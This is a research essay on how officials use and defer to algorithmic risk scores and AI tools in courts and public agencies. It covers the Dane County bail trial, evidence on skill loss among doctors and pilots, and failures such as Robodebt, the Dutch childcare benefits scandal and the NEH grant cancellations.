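Suppose a court releases 700 of 1,000 arrested people and jails the other 300. It can find out how many of the 700 are arrested again, but not how many of the 300 would have been. If a judge following a risk score would have released 100 of those 300, nobody can check whether that would have been a mistake. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*. They cannot assume that the 100 would have behaved like released people with similar criminal records, because the judge may have jailed them because of something the records leave out, such as a gang tattoo.

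Judges also consider more than the risk of reoffending when they sentence people. A judge may give a long sentence because the crime deserves it, even if the offender is unlikely to commit another. A researcher who treats every sentence as a prediction of reoffending will count some of these deliberate choices as errors. Bail decisions are easier to study because the law in some places allows judges to consider only whether a person will flee or be arrested again.

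A judge who overrules a score may also be right, since the scores are only fairly accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite Desmarais and colleagues' 2021 review of six tools used before trial. If one person later misbehaved and another did not, the tools would give the first the higher score 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### The trial in Dane County

The best field evidence comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers ran the first randomised trial of a risk score in a criminal court. Soon after an arrest, a court commissioner decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return, known as a signature bond, or to require cash bail. The risk score, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to rate the risks of missing court and of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and it flags a raised risk of violence. A second formula combines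 the scores with local policy to recommend either a signature bond or cash bail.

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, staff calculated the scores in every case but gave the commissioner a printout only if the case number was even (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). Either way, the commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and could hear from lawyers on both sides.

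The main analysis, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, covers 1,891 cases from the first year. The counts in Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 draft show how the printout changed decisions:

| The tool recommended | Cash bail imposed without the printout | Cash bail imposed with the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |

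Overall, the commissioner's decisions matched the recommendation 75.5% of the time when he saw it and 69.9% of the time when he did not. Most of the agreement therefore came from the commissioner and the tool reaching the same judgement independently, rather than from deference. Seeing the printout reduced disagreement by less than a fifth. It also changed who had to pay bail more than how many people did, since the share who had to pay stayed at about a quarter.

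### Whether the printout improved decisions

Random assignment avoids part of the selective labels problem. Nobody can count the people who had to pay bail but would have stayed out of trouble without it. However, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released on a signature bond. If a larger share of one group gets signature bonds and stays out of trouble, the commissioner must be imposing unnecessary bail on a smaller share of that group.

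In the first analysis, by Imai and colleagues, 52.4% of people in the group without the printout and 53.1% in the group with it received a signature bond and were not arrested for a new crime. The share who received a signature bond and were then arrested was 22.4% without the printout and 21.3% with it. Both results were better with the printout, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found no significant change in errors.

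They also estimated what would have happened if the county had always followed the tool. No group in the trial worked this way, and nobody could observe how people who were denied a signature bond would have behaved on one, so the estimates had to allow for every possible outcome among those people. Even so, the tool alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioner did. There was no clear difference between the two in how many people would be released and then commit crimes.

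On these estimates, the commissioner did better overall if imposing unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a new crime. Below that ratio, the evidence is inconclusive. The trial therefore gives some support to keeping a human in charge, but a voter who cares much more about preventing crime than about avoiding unnecessary bail could reasonably be unconvinced.

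The full trial had much the same result. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (2024), Danser, Greiner and colleagues report that the printout moved decisions modestly towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 for the risk of a new crime, for example, signature bonds fell from 58% to 45%. But 28% of the group with the printout were involved in new criminal activity, compared with 27% of the group without it. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

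Danser and colleagues suggest two reasons. The scores did not separate risky people from safe ones very well, and bail had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave on one kind of bond but not on another. If so, even a perfect score could have prevented little crime, and the trial is a poor test of what a better tool could do where the decision has more effect on behaviour.

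### One commissioner, every other case

Accounts differ on how many judges took part in the trial. Raji and Liu say there was only one in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), while Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write of "judges". According to the county's interim report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), one commissioner, Jason Hanson, held "the overwhelming majority" of the hearings. The trial therefore has many cases but provides little evidence about how officials differ, and a more trusting commissioner might have followed the tool far more often.

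Hanson treated the printout as information rather than as an instruction. He looked first at the risk score for missing court and the facts behind it, then at whether the person already had a case pending, which the prosecutor did not always know. He paid little attention to the violence flag and doubted that the recommendation was based on evidence. Part of the printout's value to him therefore came from a good search of the records, which a clerk could have done without producing a score.

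He was also sure that the tool helped. He called it "the best tool I have" and said he would be "astonished" if it turned out to have no effect on crime, missed court dates or time in jail. The final results showed no such effect. Like the laboratory participants who praised misleading AI advisers, he could not tell from experience whether the advice improved his results, because a commissioner rarely learns what would have happened under a different decision.

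The trial may understate the tool's influence. Hanson said that as he became familiar with it, he got better at guessing parts of the score in cases where he had no printout. If so, the tool also affected the group without printouts, which would make the two groups look more alike. Raji and Liu add that people like to decide consistently, so a judge who sees a score in only half of cases may give it less weight than one who always sees it. They show this with a model and simulations, so the size of the effect in a real court is unknown.

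The trial is also limited as evidence about dependence because it required Hanson to decide about half of his cases without the tool, which kept him in practice. A county that printed the scores for every case would lose that benefit.

### What judges lose by overruling a good algorithm

A well-known simulation suggests that human discretion can make pretrial decisions much worse. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm to predict which defendants would misbehave before trial. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that following it could have cut crime by up to 24.7% or detention by up to 41.9%, while also reducing racial disparities. "Crime" here mainly means failure to appear in court rather than offenses such as robbery.

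Kleinberg and colleagues had to deal with selective labels in their simulation without a randomised trial. The courts assigned cases to judges at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. If a lenient judge releases 90 defendants in every 100 and a strict one releases 80, the outcomes of the extra ten show roughly what would have happened if the strict judge had released more people. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions.

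The gains came largely from consistency. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. They also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous if the charge was serious. An algorithm that Kleinberg and colleagues trained only to imitate the judges did better than the judges did, presumably because it learned their usual reasoning without the distractions that affected them on a given day.

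This seems to contradict the Dane County result, where the tool alone did worse in one important respect, but the tools were very different. The Public Safety Assessment adds up a few whole-number weights, while Kleinberg and colleagues used a method that builds many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The decisions also differed in effect, since jail prevents people from missing court much more reliably than a modest cash payment does. Finally, a simulation in which everyone obeys the algorithm estimates what a court could gain, and judges who can overrule the algorithm may gain much less.

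In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm advising them when they overruled it, and that most of these judges did no better than if they had overruled it at random.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, these judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. Weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of behavior. The better judges apparently made good overrides by picking out useful facts that the algorithm did not have. But only about six of the 62 judges in the study did better than the algorithm, which is too few to say with confidence what made them good.

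A court could let only its best judges overrule the algorithm, but it would first have to identify them, and counting overrides would not do that. A less drastic remedy is to let the algorithm decide only the kinds of cases in which judges make systematic mistakes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2024 reanalysis of Kleinberg's data by Rambachan, which estimated that at least 20% of judges made such mistakes. In that reanalysis, the remedy improved on human decisions, whereas the benefit of letting an algorithm decide every case depended on how one weighed crime against detention.

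### Virginia's fading tool

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003 to identify offenders who could safely be kept out of prison. Judges changed some sentences in response, but Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, detected neither a gain in public safety nor a fall in imprisonment. The judges departed from the recommendations systematically, which suggests they had other aims. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient departures, while black offenders tended to receive longer sentences than the tool alone would imply.

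Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. Their simulation is less certain than Kleinberg's because it assumes that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If it is roughly right, Virginia lost much of the benefit it wanted from the tool because judges used their discretion.

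The tool's influence on Virginia judges declined over time, contrary to the argument that reliance grows. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this should reassure people who fear automation bias in courts. It is good evidence that judges do not always come to treat advice as an order once they are used to it, and these judges were clearly not dependent on the tool. But they also got little benefit from it. A more useful tool might have kept its influence, so the Virginia evidence does not show whether officials can stay independent of AI that they have good reason to use.

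### Why some officials overrule and others accept

How often officials follow advice varies widely, even between two courts in Wisconsin. In Milwaukee, court commissioners overrode fewer than 10% of their tool's bail recommendations, according to an early count reported by the Wisconsin Law Journal (2012).

| Officials | Recommendations followed | Rate of agreement without seeing them |
|---|---|---|
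| Dane County commissioner | 75.5% | 69.9% |
| Milwaukee commissioners | More than 90% | Unknown |
| Spanish police | About 95% | Unknown |
| Polish job centre clerks | More than 99% | Unknown |

The gap in the last column is serious. The software barely affects Spanish officers if they would have reached the same conclusion 93% of the time on their own, but it largely determines how much protection a woman gets if they would have agreed only 60% of the time. The Polish figure is easier to interpret because lack of time was the clerks' main reason for not overruling the system.

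Time cannot be the whole explanation, because hearings in Dane County usually lasted three to seven minutes and Hanson still departed from about a quarter of the recommendations he saw. He didn't have to find all the arguments himself, since a prosecutor and a defence lawyer were in the room and he often asked them to explain why they disagreed with the printout. A clerk in a job centre normally has nobody to argue against the computer's advice. A few minutes may be enough to reject bad advice if somebody else has already looked for its faults.

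Formal discretion explains even less, because all four groups were allowed to depart from the recommendation. The consequences of using that discretion probably matter more. Polish clerks feared trouble with their supervisors if they departed from it. In Milwaukee, the presiding judge for serious crimes had said that the system would be sound if commissioners and judges followed it 85% of the time, and was pleased when they exceeded that figure. Commissioners who knew this had a reason to follow the recommendation.

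Judges also have more status than clerks, which may make it easier for them to disagree with a machine. But commissioners in Dane County and Milwaukee had similar jobs in the same state and followed their tools at different rates. The tools also differed. Dane County's was often harsher than Hanson, whereas Milwaukee's may have recommended what its commissioners would have done anyway.

There is better evidence that blame affects judges' decisions. If a judge releases someone who then commits a murder, the public hears about it, but nobody can identify which prisoners would have behaved well if released. This gap in the data, called the selective labels problem, protects judges who are too harsh. An AI recommendation to release can also give lenient judges some protection, because they can point to it if something goes wrong.

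Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges in Kentucky who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the predictions of risk stayed the same. The recommendations gave judges no new information about the defendant, so they must have affected decisions in some other way. Albright's results are consistent with judges expecting less blame when they followed a recommendation, although judges may also have taken it as a statement of what the court system wanted.

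Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. The judges' skill and status probably changed little in those weeks, but overruling the algorithm had become riskier for their careers.

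In this case, elections seem to have made judges more likely to follow an algorithm's advice without making the public safer. This is awkward for a democracy, which relies on elections to hold officials accountable for their decisions. Voters could improve those incentives only if they heard about unnecessary detention as well as crimes by released defendants, but nobody can observe whether detention was unnecessary in an individual case.

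### From scores to language models

Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, the facts used to calculate the scores in the Dane County cases and asked it to recommend either a signature bond or cash bail. Its recommendations, like the tool's, would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioner's decisions did. This is weak evidence about current AI because the best models of 2026 are far more capable, and because Llama 3 received only a short list of facts, while the commissioner also had the police account and the lawyers' arguments.

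The best judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues seem to have beaten the algorithm by using facts it did not have. A court would probably give a newer language model the whole case file, which may leave judges with fewer such facts and weaken the case for human discretion. Judges would still see how a witness behaves and could ask questions that nobody had asked, but they would find it harder to justify an override based on something in the file by saying that the model had not seen it.

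Studies of scores don't show how often officials will accept a language model's advice. The laboratory results suggest that an adviser that argues for its recommendation and prepares the file can be much more persuasive than a number, but the court studies of scores did not test this.

The findings about blame are more likely to carry over, because they concern the official's position more than the technology. A referee who signs a wrong draft can say that the approved system wrote it, but one who rejects a draft and makes a mistake bears the blame alone. Better AI could strengthen this incentive to sign, since wrongly overruling a system looks worse when the system is usually right.

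Errors will often be harder to measure than they were for bail. A court can count missed hearings and new arrests, but no later event shows whether a benefits ruling applied the law correctly. Nevada could still borrow the Dane County design by withholding the tool's draft in odd-numbered appeals. Experienced referees could decide a sample of appeals from both groups again, without seeing the draft or the original ruling. Comparing the results would show how much the tool changes rulings and whether it improves them. Withholding the draft would also give referees regular practice at deciding appeals without the tool.

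## Evidence on whether skills fade when AI does the work

Regular practice matters only if referees get worse without it. Once an AI tool drafts their rulings, that could happen in three ways. An experienced referee may forget how to weigh conflicting testimony. A new referee who has only corrected drafts may never learn. A referee who still knows how may have stopped bothering because the drafts are usually right. If the tool failed, all three might issue the same bad ruling, but the referee who had stopped bothering could recover in days, while the one who never learned would need to train from the beginning.

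### Polish doctors on days without AI

The best-known evidence of fading skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist searches the bowel with a camera. Growths called adenomas can turn into cancer, so hospitals judge endoscopists partly by the share of examinations in which they find at least one. In late 2021 four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but ran it only on certain days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

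Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of those examinations before AI was introduced (226 of 795) and in 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648). Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. The 19 endoscopists averaged nearly 28 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

But this was an observational study with no comparison group of centres that never used AI, and other things also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, up from 795 in the first. The drop was about the same size after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but the researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients had come. Busier doctors may also have hurried, and there was no record of how long they spent looking.

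The results on days with AI add to the doubt. On those days, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had found before they had any AI, although that gap could be due to chance. In randomised trials, AI has raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points. Either the doctors had become so much worse that the AI could not make up for it, or the patients who came in 2022 had fewer adenomas to find. Five of the 19 endoscopists also account for about two-thirds of the fall.

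If the effect is real, Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without AI. Forgetting is probably not the cause, since people with decades of experience are unlikely to forget how to spot an adenoma in three months. In a published letter with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest a more benign possibility, that doctors who trust AI to spot growths focus on other parts of the examination. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe the study as a source of hypotheses rather than firm conclusions.

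### Norway and Japan

Later research has not confirmed the Polish result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
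|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. This is reassuring, but less so for the experienced doctors. The AI did not help them find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it, in which case using it was unlikely to erode their skills. The figures are also compatible with a fall of up to about five percentage points.

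Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss may therefore be temporary, which would fit a lapse of attention better than a lost skill.

However, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found no decline even among doctors who still had AI available. One Japanese centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms, and the detection rate in the rooms without it did not fall from 2021 to 2023. Doctors could have improved for other reasons over those three years, which could hide a small loss of skill. Given all three studies, the Polish result is a warning worth testing but is not yet an established effect.

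AI can also improve a service even if it weakens its users' skills. Calafiore's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (2026) describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. The detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that got AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at those that did not. A hospital that always uses AI could find more adenomas every year while its doctors got worse at finding them unaided, and its records would show only the improvement until the AI failed.

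### Airline pilots

Airlines have used automation for much longer. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 Boeing 747 pilots fly a simulator with and without various automatic systems.

Most of the pilots could still hold their course, height and speed reasonably well by hand, although only two said they ever practised without the autopilot and the display that tells them how to steer. They had much more trouble with the mental tasks that computers normally handle. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one of the 16 avoided every significant error.

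The researchers also secretly disabled the fault warnings and gave each pilot a faulty altimeter. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five never compared the faulty altimeter with the others in the cockpit. All five then strayed from their assigned altitude, as did seven of the 11 who had checked. A referee could likewise notice that a draft looks odd and sign it without opening the file.

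Pilots whose minds wandered more during the flight made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues think pilots may keep their mental skills if they closely follow what the automation is doing. But the researchers did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers or compare them with pilots who had flown without automation, so the experiment cannot show how much skill the pilots had lost.

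Pilots' manual flying skills can fade too. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on an approach flown by hand. Long-haul pilots did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did. Long-haul crews use a lot of automation but also make only a few flights a month, so the autopilot may not be the main cause of the gap. If casework is similar, how recently a referee has worked without AI may be a better guide to her ability to do so than her twenty years in the job.

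*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024) compared active pilots with pilots who hadn't flown for up to two years. Gathering and combining information, which is most of what a caseworker does, seemed to suffer more than planning or communicating. However, each group had only eight pilots, and the inactive pilots had stopped flying altogether rather than handed the work to a computer.

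The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in January 2013 by urging airlines to give pilots more chances to fly by hand. Later that year it issued a rule requiring training in manual flying, but gave airlines until 2019 to comply. The Department of Transportation's inspector general complained in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) that the FAA did not know how often pilots flew by hand, or whether its advice had changed anything. The FAA estimated that automation was in use for 90% of flight time.

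The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) lists manoeuvres that airlines must train pilots to fly by hand, such as a takeoff with a failed engine. It also advises, but does not require, airlines to let pilots occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals by hand. Permission may not be enough. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* reports that pilots worry about how a hand-flown approach will look in the airline's flight data, much as Polish job centre clerks worried about their supervisors.

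### Learning with a language model

The endoscopists and pilots mostly learned their jobs before they relied on automation. Bainbridge also worried about people who start work after automation arrives. Experiments with language models have begun to test how well such people learn.

In a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues, roughly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without unrestricted access to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that the students with GPT-4 did 48% better than the others during practice but 17% worse in an exam everyone took without AI. A version designed to guide students largely avoided this harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026). The effect on skills may therefore depend as much on how people use AI as on whether they use it.

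Even a few minutes of AI help can affect how people perform without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fractions, and about half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that would give them the answer if they asked. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning. Those who had used it solved fewer of the last three problems and gave up more readily than those who had worked alone. This is more likely because the people without AI had benefited from the practice and the others had got used to not trying than because anyone had forgotten fractions in a few minutes.

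Programmers may face the same problem. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which people with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar library (a collection of ready-made code). According to the review, none of these experiments establishes a lasting loss of skill.

By contrast, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports an experiment that found no detectable harm from having used AI. Randomly chosen participants had AI for a task that included finding the root cause of a problem, then all participants answered questions about that problem without AI. Having used AI helped people with less education do modestly better. This task is closer to policy analysis than fractions are. But because the questions covered a problem participants had just worked on, those who had used AI may have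 remembered a good answer without getting any better at solving new problems.

Trainee endoscopists may benefit too. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that those who trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than those who trained without it, though the study covered only six people. Calafiore quotes an editorial's concern that AI could instead hide trainees' weaknesses until it is taken away.

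Managers may not notice such weaknesses in people's everyday work. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had chosen to use AI on logic puzzles later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had not. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to choose AI, so AI may not have caused the gap. But the people who chose AI did better with it than they later did alone, so an office that relied on such results to judge how well its staff could work without AI would overestimate them.

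### How far this applies to casework

No study in public administration appears to have tested whether caseworkers or policy analysts make worse decisions without AI after using it for a long time. The pilots' results are probably the closest match for casework, because casework involves the kind of thinking the pilots found hard rather than manual skill.

Casework may be more vulnerable to skill loss than medicine in one respect, because the AI can leave people much less to practise. In the colonoscopy studies, the AI only marks spots on a screen, and the doctor still steers the camera, examines the bowel and removes the growths. Nevada's tool drafts the whole ruling. Reviewing the drafts carefully gives the referee some practice, but a referee who skims them gets little.

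Referees have more time than pilots, but a decline in their skill would be harder to spot, because benefits offices have no measure as simple as the adenoma detection rate and do not normally test staff in simulators. Skill in policy analysis is even harder to test, because an analyst may finish only a few large projects a year, each on a different subject, and colleagues may reasonably disagree about whether the conclusions were right.

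The Polish detection rate fell by about a fifth. If the share of AI errors caught by staff in the invented office fell by the same proportion, from 80% to about 63%, checking would still be worthwhile when the AI was wrong in 5% of cases. A moderate loss of skill among experienced people is therefore unlikely to lead an office to give up its checks. New staff who had never learned to decide a case could be much worse at finding errors.

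### How an office can forget when nobody in it does

Suppose an appeals office has 40 experienced referees and four retire each year. AI handles more of the work, so the office does not replace them. After five years it has 20 referees, all as skilled as ever. Testing them would show no decline, but without AI the office could decide only half as many appeals as before.

Now suppose the office replaces everyone who retires, but the recruits only correct AI drafts. After five years it still has 40 referees, but 20 of them have never written a ruling by themselves, and no one could tell this from staff numbers.

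A study designed like the Polish one would miss both losses, because Budzyń and colleagues excluded anyone who did not work in both periods. That is the right way to test whether individuals got worse, but it cannot detect what an office loses when people leave. The US General Services Administration, which shed thousands of staff while automating, could have lost capacity even if everyone who stayed is as skilled as before.

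Capacity lost in this way is also slower to restore. Pedersen and colleagues cite an estimate that trainee endoscopists need 325 colonoscopies on men and 539 on women to reach an adequate detection rate. An experienced doctor who has only stopped concentrating needs far less practice. An office that has stopped training people has to wait while recruits learn the job, and it needs someone who still knows it well enough to teach them.

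## Public schemes that went wrong and how they were corrected

Staff who can still spot mistakes help little if nobody with power acts on what they find. In three of the four schemes described here, people inside government objected early, but the harm continued. The technology ranged from simple division to a chatbot, which helps separate the harm AI does from the harm a government can do without it.

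### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services tried to recover benefits it had overpaid through a scheme the public called Robodebt. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but tax records showed annual earnings. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* explains that from July 2015 the department spread the annual figure evenly over the year and, if the resulting average differed from what a person had reported, treated the difference as a debt.

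Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging her earnings over the whole year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. To disprove this, she has to find old payslips, possibly from many years earlier, since the scheme went back to the financial year 2010–11.

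There were several chances to stop the scheme. In late 2014, before it began, government lawyers advised that the law did not allow debts calculated in this way. Tribunals later struck down averaging in numerous individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But each decision settled only one person's debt, and the department did not appeal, so no higher court ruled on the method. Oversight agencies also held inquiries, but the scheme continued. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes that the Royal Commission that later investigated was scathing about two of these agencies, the offices of the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner.

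In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that one woman's debt was unlawful, and it stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts. By then it had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts that the scheme had already drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. If the debts were spread evenly over the scheme's four years and four months, about A$1.2 billion of them came after 2016. The true figure was probably higher, because the scheme began as a pilot and grew.

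The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that income averaging, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. The method did not learn from data or predict anything, so Robodebt is much better evidence about automating a bad rule than about machine learning. A clerk who applied averaging by hand would have made the same mistake, but more slowly, and might have telephoned the employer to check.

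### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance and used machine learning to look for fraud. A model trained on past cases gave applications a risk score, and staff examined the high-scoring ones. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded that the tax authority had treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory.

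The model affected which parents came under suspicion, but the penalty came from officials and judges, who read the law as all or nothing. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove that she had paid the last €200 of her own share of the fees might have to repay the full €10,000. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the childcare agency those parents used. A model without the nationality indicator would have sent fewer foreign parents into this process, but the parents it selected would have been treated the same way.

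An internal legal adviser wrote in a 2017 memo that the authority had treated parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on it. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of more than 200 families that August, with little immediate effect. The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL, two persistent members of parliament, and a lawyer for some of the families did much to change this. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*. It blamed ministers, officials, the parliament that had passed the law, and the judges who had applied it harshly. The government resigned in January 2021, more than six years after the first mass stoppages of payments in 2014.

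Ramos and Stojmenova Duh write that a "self-learning system" led to wrongful accusations against roughly 35,000 families in 2021. But 2021 was the year the government fell, and they leave out how much of the damage came from the law. The case does show that a discriminatory score can do great harm even when people make the final decision, if those people already treat a flagged parent as a cheat.

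### Arkansas and the nurses

For about 17 years, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgement to decide how many hours of help at home a disabled person needed, commonly up to 56 a week, according to Midpage (2017). In January 2016 the state gave this job to an algorithm. It sorted people into groups by their diagnosis and their answers to questions about their needs, and each group had a fixed number of hours per person. Most people were limited to fewer than 40 hours a week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018).

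The plaintiffs in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) said their care hours had fallen by 43% on average, according to a summary of the Arkansas Supreme Court's decision. For somebody with 56 hours, a cut of that size would leave about 32. The algorithm followed fixed rules that anyone who had them could have applied on paper, but a nurse who thought the result dangerous could no longer change it.

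There was a case for the algorithm, because two nurses may give different hours of care to people with the same needs. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, the federal Medicaid agency, which might have acted as a check, had approved the programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. The public might have objected in advance, but the plaintiffs said the state's official notice of the new rules did not mention the change of method.

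Seven people sued in January 2017 and won a temporary order protecting their own hours. The state's Supreme Court upheld the order that November. On 14 May 2018 a judge barred the algorithm for everyone because the state had not given proper public notice. The ruling did not decide whether the hours were right. Within days, the state issued an emergency rule that let it keep using the algorithm, the Associated Press (2018) reported. The judge suspended the rule and held the department in contempt. In 2019 the Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding five to two because it concluded that the emergency rule had complied with the judge's order, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

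By then Arkansas was using another algorithmic tool to decide who qualified for care at all. KHOZ's *Lawsuit for in home care in Arkansas including Yellville woman continues* reports that one woman lost her care on the day the department received her appeal. In 2023 the state agreed to pay $460,000 to settle a lawsuit over improper cuts and to change its procedures, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care cuts* (2023). People who win a case on procedural grounds may have to challenge the state again when it follows the procedure correctly or buys a new tool.

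A court in West Virginia went further in a similar case. *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) describes a 27-year-old woman with severe developmental disabilities whose care budget fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a contractor began using its own secret algorithm. The court objected that nobody had told her which factors the algorithm used or why it had produced that sum. To fix this, the state would have had to explain the result, since announcing the algorithm properly would not have been enough.

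### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities is a US agency that funds historical research, museums and public education. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Judge McMahon (2026) describes how this happened in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding work that promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and the endowment's staff had rated its grants accordingly. Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the president's office, then looked for more grants to cancel. Both were in their twenties, and neither had managed grants before.

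One of them, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a factual answer of fewer than 120 characters, beginning with yes or no. Fox did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither man read the grant applications.

The words "at all" made a yes likely, since almost any museum or library hopes to share culture with more people. ChatGPT said yes to a plan to digitise old Boston Pops concerts, on the grounds that sharing cultural heritage promotes inclusion. It also said yes to an edition of ancient Roman laws and to discussions about the experiences of Chinese American veterans, but no to a project in which veterans and other people in West Texas would discuss war literature.

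Fox pasted ChatGPT's answers into his spreadsheets as the "DEI rationale" for each grant. The government could not name one case in which he had read a rationale, disagreed with it and kept the grant. This suggests he deferred to ChatGPT about the labels. But he also searched the descriptions for words such as "gay" and "tribal", and DOGE spared only about 40 grants from the Biden years. The process marked 1,057 grants as DEI and cancelled more than 300 others without that label. ChatGPT therefore influenced the stated reasons more than the outcome, and a more careful model would probably have saved few grants.

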